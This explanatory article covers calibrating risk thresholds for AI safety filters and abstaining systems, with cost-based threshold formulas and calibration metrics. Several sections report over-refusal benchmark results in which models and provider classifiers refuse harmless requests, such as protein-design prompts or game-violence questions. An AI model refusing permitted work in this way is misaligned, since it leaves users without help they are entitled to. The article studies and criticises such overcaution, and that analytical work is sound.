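# Calibrating risk thresholds in AI systems: confidence estimates, threshold tuning and excessive caution

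## What are risk thresholds, confidence estimates and excessive caution?

A risk threshold is the estimated probability of error or harm at which an AI system changes what it does. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot with a filter in front of it, and a parent asks how much paracetamol a child of 20 kilograms can take in a day. The filter rates the question 3% likely to be harmful, then compares that score with a threshold someone has chosen. The question goes through to the chatbot if the threshold is 5%, but the filter blocks it if the threshold is 1%.

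Blocking a harmless question is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. If the score is accurate, about 3 of every 100 questions that score 3% are harmful. Blocking all 100 stops those 3 but also blocks about 97 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### Doubt, harm and two meanings of risk

AI systems use the same comparison in three recurring decisions. A question-answering system answers or abstains depending on how likely its answer is to be right. A safety filter allows or blocks a request or response depending on how likely it is to be harmful. An agent (a model that can run commands or send messages by itself) acts or stops depending on how likely its next step is to do damage. Some systems state the cut-off as a minimum confidence, which is equivalent. For example, a system that answers only when it is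 at least 90% confident has a 10% risk threshold for error.

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer because it doubts that the answer is correct, and it refuses when it declines a request because it judges the request harmful. Published usage varies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ties abstention to queries that a model cannot reliably resolve, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) ties refusal to safety and ethical standards. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), however, counts refusal over potential harm as a form of abstention. Separating the two terms suits the study of thresholds better, because abstention depends on an estimate of correctness and refusal on an estimate of harm. A model that learns more pharmacology should abstain less often on dosage questions, but it should still refuse to help with a poisoning.

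"I can't help with that" can mean that a model is unable to help or that a safety policy forbids it. For *RefusalBench*, a set of test prompts about protein design, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) therefore had judges label the reason behind each response, with separate labels for claims of inability and references to a safety policy.

"Risk" can mean the probability of harm or the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A 3% chance of a stomach upset and a 3% chance of death are the same risk in the first sense. But if the upset counts as a loss of 1 and the death as a loss of 10,000, the expected losses are 0.03 and 300. A risk threshold is a cut-off on the probability, and people account for the size of the harm when they choose where to set it.

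### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate is a number that a system produces for how likely its answer or judgement is to be right. Many safety filters get theirs from a guard model, a separate language model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the calculation. A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score $z$, called a logit. The probability of harm comes from the logits of the two label words alone:

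$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3.5 below the logit for "safe", the formula gives a score of about 3%, as it did for the paracetamol question. The formula doesn't guarantee that 3% of questions with this score are harmful, even though the score looks like a probability.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Formally, a model with predicted label $\hat{y}$, true label $y$ and confidence $\hat{p}$ is perfectly calibrated if $P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. For example, predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, regardless of the score's numerical values.

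A score can rank requests well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a filter scores ten requests, giving 0.9 to each of the three harmful ones and 0.6 to each of the seven harmless ones. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.75 would separate the two groups. But if the scores were calibrated, about four of the seven requests at 0.6 would be harmful, and none is. An operator who treats the scores as probabilities and blocks whatever is more likely harmful than not will block all ten. A second filter that gives 0.3 to every request is perfectly calibrated on this set, because three in ten are harmful, but it doesn't help the operator decide which three to block.

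A reliability diagram makes miscalibration visible. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

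$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of cases. The 0.9/0.6 filter labels all ten requests harmful because every score exceeds 0.5. It is right on the three requests scored 0.9 and wrong on the seven scored 0.6, so its ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 0.10 as poor, and all nine guard models they tested in 2024 had an average ECE above that level.

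ECE has two weaknesses that matter for thresholds. It takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a score overstates or understates harm. It also gives the most weight to the score ranges that contain the most cases. If 99% of traffic is plainly harmless and scores near zero, ECE can be tiny even when the scores close to the threshold are badly off, and those are the only scores that affect a decision.

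The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures discrimination alone. It plots the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked at each threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, counting ties as half. The 0.9/0.6 filter has an AUC of 1, and the constant filter has an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system to a different point on the curve. To catch more harm without blocking more harmless requests, a system generally needs a score that better ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

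For systems that abstain, the corresponding measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. ("Risk" here means expected loss, with each error counted as a loss of 1.) A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. If a higher confidence threshold reduces this to 50 answers with 1 wrong, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 2%. That improvement depends on discrimination, because abstaining more often does not change the expected error rate if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Selective risk also means little without coverage, since a system can reach 0% by answering only one easy question.

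### Two sources of excessive caution

A system is excessively cautious when it blocks, refuses or stops more often than it should, given the consequences of stopping something safe and of allowing something harmful. This can happen because the threshold is too strict, or because the threshold is correct but the score overstates harm.

Suppose the pharmacy calculates that blocking is worthwhile only for questions that are at least 10% likely to be harmful. If its engineers set the threshold at 1%, the filter blocks the paracetamol question even though its score of 3% is accurate, and they can fix this by raising the threshold to 10%. The customer would see the same apology if the threshold were already 10% but the filter had learned from data in which drug names mostly appeared in talk of abuse, and so scored dosage questions at 30% when only 3% of them are harmful. In that case, the engineers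 would need to correct the score rather than the threshold.

Confusing the two leads to the wrong fix. Raising the threshold to 35% would let the dosage questions through, but also every other request with an accurate score of 30%, which is three times the level at which blocking becomes worthwhile. A higher threshold would work as well as correcting the scores if the filter inflated them all by one fixed rule, but not when the inflation varies by topic. Scaling down an accurate score to get round a strict threshold is also a mistake, because anyone else who relies on the score, such as a pharmacist who reviews everything above 10%, would then have a false number.

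To find out whether the scores or the threshold is the problem, reviewers can take a group of blocked requests with similar scores and label each one as harmful or harmless. If the share that was harmful is close to the score, the score is accurate and the problem is probably the threshold. If the share is far below the score, the score is probably too high. Correcting the scores or moving the threshold helps little when the filter gives harmful and harmless requests the same score because it can't tell them apart. In that case, the system needs a better filter or more information about the request.

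A chatbot that refuses in its own words has no visible score or threshold, but its refusals still allow a similar separation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed the method from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $FA$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then

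$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The quantity $d'$ measures discrimination, and under the method's assumptions it converts directly into an area under the ROC curve. The criterion $c$ acts as the threshold, and the model refuses more readily when $c$ is lower.

They held the requests fixed for each of 13 models and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. As the instructions went from vague to explicit with a default for doubtful cases, average $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363 while $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41, so more careful wording mostly moved the threshold. A model with exactly those averages would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing about 80% and 5.8%. The size of the effect is uncertain because a small language model labelled the responses, a human checker agreed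 with the final labels on only 69% of a sample, and the three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The direction looks more certain, since all 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as a model declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. Randomly sampled prompts produce very few refusals, so researchers look for over-refusal by writing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

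Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others set violence in a video game or ask about historical events. They added 200 unsafe contrasts, made where possible by minimal edits, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Annotators sorted every response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The results for 2023 models are history now, but they show why one column of such a table misleads without the other:

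| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

The unguarded Mistral model scores best on safe prompts alone, but it also fully complied with most of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its system prompt scores best if only unsafe prompts are counted, although a program that refused every request would score higher.

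In the Llama 2 rows, excessive caution seems to come from both an over-strict threshold and inflated scores. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts by more than half, and the model still did not fully comply with any unsafe prompt, as one would expect if the threshold had been too strict. Much of the remaining refusal looks like the result of inflated scores. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 still fully refused 60% of the questions that put violent words in a safe context such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to words like "kill" whatever the sentence means. They also warn that the test is better for finding faults than for showing that a model has none, since its prompts are single English questions.

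OR-Bench used language models instead of people to write its prompts, which allowed a larger set. Cui and colleagues had one model generate toxic prompts and rewrite each into several harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused and 600 toxic prompts to check whether models still refuse those. Refusal rates on the hard set are high because its prompts were selected for being refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that nearly 2% of the prompts judged safe are actually toxic, and the share may well be higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most of the models that looked safer were simply more likely to refuse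 prompts of either kind.

Any single number that combines the two errors implies a judgement about how serious each is relative to the other. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the XSTest results into one error rate, weighting the safe side by 250/450 and the unsafe side by 200/450, their shares of the test prompts. A model that complies with everything therefore scores better (44% wrong) than one that refuses everything (56% wrong). Few operators would choose those weights on purpose. Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, counts a percentage point on either side equally, which is easy to see but is also a choice.

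Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, used matched prompts that kept the protein-design task constant and changed only the protein. They calculated J as the refusal rate on dual-use proteins, those from toxins or the most dangerous pathogens, minus the refusal rate on harmless human proteins. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of Anthropic's Claude Opus, refusals on harmless proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Refusals on dual-use proteins were already at 100%, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless prompts and 81.7% of the dual-use ones, for a J of 0.787. A ranking by overall refusal rate would have put Opus 4.7 far ahead of Grok, despite its lower J. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them is not obviously right. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, all three models refused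 every time.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older tests leave newer models almost no room to improve, and shows that a refusal rate can combine the effects of several components. On OR-Bench's hard set, a classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and retraining the model to refuse less would not have reduced those blocks.

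## Where should a threshold lie, given the costs of each error?

The right threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Take a request that a calibrated filter rates as harmful with probability $p$. Let $A$ be the cost of letting a harmful request through and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the request then has an expected cost of $pA$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. The operator should block when blocking costs no more than allowing:

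$$(1-p)B \le pA \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{B}{A+B}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any choice between two classes from the cost of each error. If a missed harm costs 99 and a needless block costs 1, the system should block when the probability of harm is at least 1/(99 + 1), or 1%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. By the same formula, a threshold of $t$ implies that a missed harm is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a needless block. The pharmacy that calculated a threshold of 10% put the ratio at 9. When its engineers set the filter to 1%, they acted as if the ratio were 99.

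A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. It is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, but it suits few real decisions. The library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* includes an insurance example in which the best threshold for the company's measure of utility is around 2%.

### What belongs in the costs

Correct decisions can have costs too, so $A$ is how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block it, and $B$ is how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to allow it. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote a medical example. Missing a colorectal cancer costs 100, but finding it still costs 11, because the procedure carries risks and some patients die anyway. An unneeded procedure costs 1. Missing a cancer is therefore worse than finding it by 89,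 and the threshold for intervening is 1/90, or 1.1%. For a safety filter, $A$ can be small even when the harm is grave, because blocking a request prevents little if the information is the first result in any search engine.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known German credit dataset came with a table that assigned a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for lending to a good customer. The 1 is forgone profit, but the table records no profit when the bank lends to a good customer, so the totals are wrong. The threshold is still correct because it depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing, which is 1 for good customers and 5 for bad ones. The bank should refuse when the chance of default is above 1/6, or 17%. If an analyst added the missing profit without removing the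 charge for turning good customers away, the profit would count twice and the threshold would rise to 2/7, or 29%.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains \$20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses \$20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Under the rule, the bank should refuse a \$100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a \$5,000 payment when it is above 2.3%. A safety filter that uses one threshold for every topic makes no such adjustment, even between a risk of stomach upset and a risk of mass poisoning.

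Some developers build the costs into the score by changing the mix of training examples. Under Elkan's formula, they can make a 50% cut-off equivalent to a 1% threshold by keeping only one in every 99 harmless examples. In principle, a request with a 1% chance of harm then scores 50%. Elkan advises against this for standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods because changing the mix has little effect on what they learn. He recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

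### Chow's rule for abstaining

The same comparison gives a minimum confidence for a system that can abstain. Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1, a right answer as 0 and an abstention as $c$. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected cost of $1-q$, so the system should answer when $1-q \le c$, which means

$$q \ge 1 - c$$

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), sets the threshold by how bad it is to hand off a question compared with answering it wrongly. If handing a question to a pharmacist is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the chatbot should answer whenever it is at least 90% sure.

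For a yes-or-no question, abstaining can be better than answering only if $c$ is below one half, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. When a question has many possible answers, the best guess may have only a 20% chance of being right, so abstaining can be better even at higher values of $c$. If a test gives zero marks both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", $c$ is 1 and guessing is never worse than abstaining.

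With two labels, the rule is to answer no when the probability of "yes" is below $c$, answer yes when it is above $1-c$, and abstain in between. At $c = 0.2$, the thresholds are 20% and 80%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls, so 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. They therefore replace the probability estimate with two classifiers, one trained for each threshold.

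### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A safety filter with human reviewers also has three options, but its two errors rarely cost the same. Let $r$ be the cost of a review, including the user's wait, and assume at first that reviewers are always right. Allowing costs $pA$, reviewing costs $r$ and blocking costs $(1-p)B$. The cheapest policy is to

- allow when $p < r/A$,
- block when $p > 1 - r/B$,
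- review everything in between.

With $A = 99$, $B = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the filter allows requests with a risk below 0.2%, blocks those above 80% and sends the rest to a person. Without reviewers, it would block everything at 1% or above.

Review helps, for example, with a group of 1,000 requests that each have a 3% chance of being harmful. Allowing them all costs 30 × 99 = 2,970. Blocking them all costs 970, one for each harmless request, so the two-way filter blocks them. Reviewing them all costs 200, and the 970 harmless requests get through. Review also catches some harm that the two-way filter missed, because requests with a 0.2% to 1% chance of being harmful now go to a person. Review stops being worthwhile when $r$ reaches $AB/(A+B)$, here 0.99, which is the expected cost of allowing or blocking a request at the 1% threshold.

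The 80% figure depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are accurate. Suppose they approve a share $m$ of the harmful requests they see but never block a harmless one. A review then costs $r + pmA$ on average, and blocking becomes the cheaper choice at

$$p \ge \frac{B - r}{B + mA}$$

| Share of harmful requests that reviewers approve | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 80% |
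| 1% | 0.20% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.21% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 3.8% |

If reviewers miss one harmful request in 20, the blocking threshold should fall from 80% to 13%, because each miss costs 99. That is still far above the 1% threshold without review, so even imperfect review saves many harmless requests from being blocked. But an operator who assumes the reviewers are perfect will keep the threshold at 80% and send them many requests that the filter should have blocked.

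Reviewers also have limited time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases the classifier leaves undecided below a set level. In the example here, an operator can meet such a limit by setting $r$ higher than the actual cost of a review. Raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 narrows the review band from 0.2%–80% to 0.8%–20%, which keeps the cases where a review helps most.

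An operator who leaves the band wide needs a rule for the cases that reviewers never reach. The sensible default is to apply the original 1% threshold to them. Blocking them all would make the filter stricter than it was without reviewers, because it would block requests scored between 0.2% and 1%. Allowing them all would let through requests with up to an 80% chance of being harmful.

### Rare harm and net benefit

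When harm is rare, most of a good filter's flags can be wrong. Suppose 0.1% of one million requests are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 950/10,940, or 8.7%. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of 49%. The filter's scores also depend on the harmful share, so they need correcting when it changes.

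Whether a filter with a precision of 8.7% is worth using depends on the relative costs of its errors. If a missed harmful request costs 99 times as much as a needless block, the million requests would cost 1,000 × 99 = 99,000 with no filter, counting each needless block as 1. With the filter, they would cost 50 × 99 = 4,950 for the missed harm plus 9,990 for the needless blocks, or 14,940. At the pharmacy's ratio of 9, the total would be 9,000 without the filter and 10,440 with it, so the pharmacy would do better to switch this filter off.

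Net benefit expresses this comparison in one number. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical prediction models by the decisions they lead to. For $N$ cases, with $TP$ harmful requests blocked and $FP$ harmless requests blocked,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{FP}{N}$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ equals $B/A$, so it converts needless blocks into an equivalent number of missed harms. At a threshold of 1%, the filter's net benefit per million requests is 950 − 9,990/99, or about 849, so the filter is worth as much as one that stops 849 harmful requests and never blocks a harmless one. At 10%, the net benefit is 950 − 9,990/9, or −160.

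A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of blocking everything and of blocking nothing. Blocking nothing always scores zero. If the model falls below the higher of these two lines at a given threshold, using it there does harm, however well it ranks cases. Rothblum and Yona cite a study of British patients by Collins and Altman in which the Framingham score, a standard estimate of heart disease risk, overstated the risk. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, using the score was worse than using no model.

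### When the probabilities are somewhat wrong

The cost-ratio rule assumes calibrated scores. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* explains that the threshold depends on the costs alone only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise it also depends on the share of positive cases and the model's error rates. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

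Rothblum and Yona ask what an operator should do who knows only that the scores may be off by up to some amount $\alpha$. They choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the net benefit lost by not having used the best threshold in hindsight. Write $t^*$ for the threshold that would be right under perfect calibration. If no score is off by more than $\alpha$, their answer for the lower part of the scale is

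$$\hat t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t^* \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t^* - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t^* \le \alpha \\ t^* & \text{if } \alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

with a mirror image near 100%. For most thresholds, then, moderate miscalibration is no reason to move. The exception is a threshold so close to zero or one that the possible error is larger than the distance to the end of the scale.

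The reason is that a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose allowing a harmful request costs 99 and blocking a harmless one costs 1, so that $t^*$ is 1%, and the scores may be off by 1.5 percentage points. With a 1% threshold, the filter may allow a request whose true probability of harm is 2.5%, which would cost 1.5 more on average than blocking it. Blocking a request scored just above 1% can't cost more than 1, even if the request is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% reduces the first loss to 1, equal to the second. If the scores may be off by 2 points or more, the formula gives a threshold of zero, and the filter blocks everything.

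This can make a lot of blocking look justified, so it matters how realistic the assumed error is. Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from two trials with 2,159 brain-injury patients, using a model that predicted death within six months. Thresholds based on the model's largest calibration error often reduced net benefit, because the largest errors came from a high-risk range with few patients. Thresholds based on its expected calibration error increased net benefit slightly. The cautious thresholds helped most when the model had little training data, or when it was applied to patients with hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), for whom it was poorly calibrated. With more training data, assuming a large error lost much of the model's value.

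The formula also doesn't account for what the operator knows about the direction of the errors. If reviewers have found that the filter overstates harm, lowering the threshold makes the filter even more overcautious.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, reach a less drastic conclusion from a different kind of guarantee. They study forecasts that cover several outcomes at once, for which full calibration is impractical because the data needed grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. They show that if the forecasts have a weaker property, decision calibration, acting on them as they stand gives the best worst-case result. For a filter, decision calibration means that the average score of blocked requests matches the share of them that are harmful, and that the same is true of allowed requests, though individual scores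 may still be wrong. Operators can check this by labelling a sample of blocked requests and a sample of allowed ones, which is much easier than verifying every score. Rothblum and Yona's formula is better suited to an operator who has no such labels.

### Who sets the costs, and can a catastrophe have one?

None of these rules gives values for $A$ and $B$. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* notes that physicians' judgements tend to differ from those of patients, whose views ultimately matter more. An analysis for society as a whole must also count costs that neither group bears, such as lost productivity. With AI filters, the costs fall even more unevenly. The operator takes the blame when a filter misses something harmful, while a user with a harmless question bears most of the cost of a needless block. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore set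 the ratio too high and the threshold too low.

Asking people how many false alarms they would accept to find one real case can be easier than asking them how harmful each kind of error is. If finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the threshold for surgery is a cancer risk of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. Someone more worried about missing a cancer might accept 99 unnecessary operations, which lowers the threshold to 1%. The same article recommends collecting a range of such answers and testing the model at thresholds across that range.

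Catastrophic harm is harder to fit into the rule. If no number of inconvenienced users could outweigh a pandemic, then $A$ is infinite and the threshold is zero. The filter must then block any request with the slightest chance of contributing to a pandemic, including most questions about biology. Nobody who runs a useful system does this. Any threshold above zero implies a finite ratio, even if the operator never stated one. A threshold of 0.1%, for example, implies that a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a needless block.

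That reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. An operator may have started from a limit instead of a price, for instance that at most 5% of harmful requests may get through, and then blocked as little as the limit allowed. The resulting threshold still implies a ratio, but the ratio is a by-product that shifts whenever the traffic does, and nobody has endorsed it as a valuation. Working it out remains useful, because an absurd ratio is a sign that the limit needs another look. (Choosing a cut-off that keeps to such a limit on new data is a statistical problem of its own.)

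The stronger objection to the rule is practical, because nobody can check whether very small scores are accurate. If the operator accepts a ratio of ten million to one, the threshold is about one in ten million. Reviewers would have to label about 100 million requests with that score to find even ten harmful ones. Under Rothblum and Yona's formula, a possible error of two in ten million is enough to make the filter block everything. For harms of this size, the operator can't rely on a general filter's score and needs better evidence, such as a narrower filter for the few topics where the harm is possible, or a check on who is asking.

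For less extreme harms, people can often agree on a filter without agreeing on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless block. In the example of one million requests, the filter is better than no filter if a missed harm is at least 10.5 times as bad as a needless block. Blocking everything would stop the last 50 harmful requests but also block 989,010 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than about 19,800 times as bad. Anyone who puts the ratio between those two figures should prefer the filter to either extreme.

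## How is confidence measured, and how accurate is it?

The cost rules above require a probability, and developers can get one from a language model in four main ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, ask it how sure it is, check whether its repeated answers agree, or train a small classifier on its activations (the numbers the network computes internally while producing an answer). An operator can't safely compare any of these estimates with a threshold until someone has checked them against labelled cases.

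### Token probabilities

Language models assign probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a single label such as "unsafe", the label's probability is the confidence estimate, as with the guard models in the first section. For an answer of $n$ tokens, a common measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{question}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

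This measure is low when each token was likely given the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, keeps long answers from seeming uncertain just because they are long. The measure takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

The probability a model assigns to an answer is a flawed measure of confidence because it depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model is asked who discovered penicillin and gives "Fleming" and "Alexander Fleming" a probability of 45% each. Judged by either figure alone, the model seems unsure, although it puts 90% on the same man.

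Single-label judgements can also depend on which letter stands for which answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety test sets by choosing (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it. Hu then swapped the letters for four of the models and three of the test sets. In 4 of the 12 combinations, a model that had mostly missed harm now mostly raised false alarms, or the reverse. On a set of everyday moral judgements, OLMo 2 7B went from flagging 3% of acceptable actions to flagging 73%. Its token probabilities apparently reflected a bias towards the letter B as well as a judgement about the action.

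### Stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as part of its answer. A phrase such as "almost certainly" can be compared with a threshold only after someone has measured how often answers containing it are right, so most studies ask the model for a number instead.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer to each of 200 four-option questions and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. They ran every model three times. The first author wrote the questions and kept them private, so that models could not have trained on them. There are 50 of each kind: physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day.

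The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives a penalty of 1, and one given with 60% confidence receives a penalty of 0.36. A model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

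| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Random guess, stated as 25% | 0.1875 | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by a wide margin, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. An operator would gain little by tuning a threshold for such a model, because any threshold between the two clusters leads to almost the same decisions.

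The ranking of the leading models is less certain. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875, while a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would score 0. On calibration error alone, GPT-5 Standard matches Opus 4.6, and the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, beats both. The gaps between the leading models are also about as large as the variation between runs.

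The results are also hard to interpret because the benchmark counts a refusal as a guess made with 25% confidence. Most refusals were of word-recall questions, usually on copyright grounds, so a refusal based on policy can be scored as uncertainty. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models gave 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which suggests that some of the answers were guessable.

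High stated confidence is a weak safeguard if a model is often wrong when it is sure. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested models on inferring the hidden aim of a multi-turn jailbreak, a conversation designed to get round a model's safety training. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and Qwen3-235B 47.7%. A calibrated model would be wrong at most 10% of the time. Another language model judged which answers were right, so these figures carry its errors too. (Whether models act on the confidence they state is a separate question.)

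### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model gives the same answer each time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers vary. Simple agreement is the share of samples that match the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups answers by meaning first, so "Fleming" and "Alexander Fleming" count as one. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $n_k$ of the $K$ samples fall in group $k$, the entropy is

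$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{K}\log\frac{n_k}{K}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If eight name Fleming and two name Pasteur, the entropy is about 0.50. Higher entropy means more doubt, but converting it to a probability of error requires fitting it to labelled answers.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If ten samples all name Pasteur, the entropy is 0 even when Pasteur is the wrong answer. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such errors when Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA. A large group of its answers had an entropy of 0, and these included both right and wrong answers.

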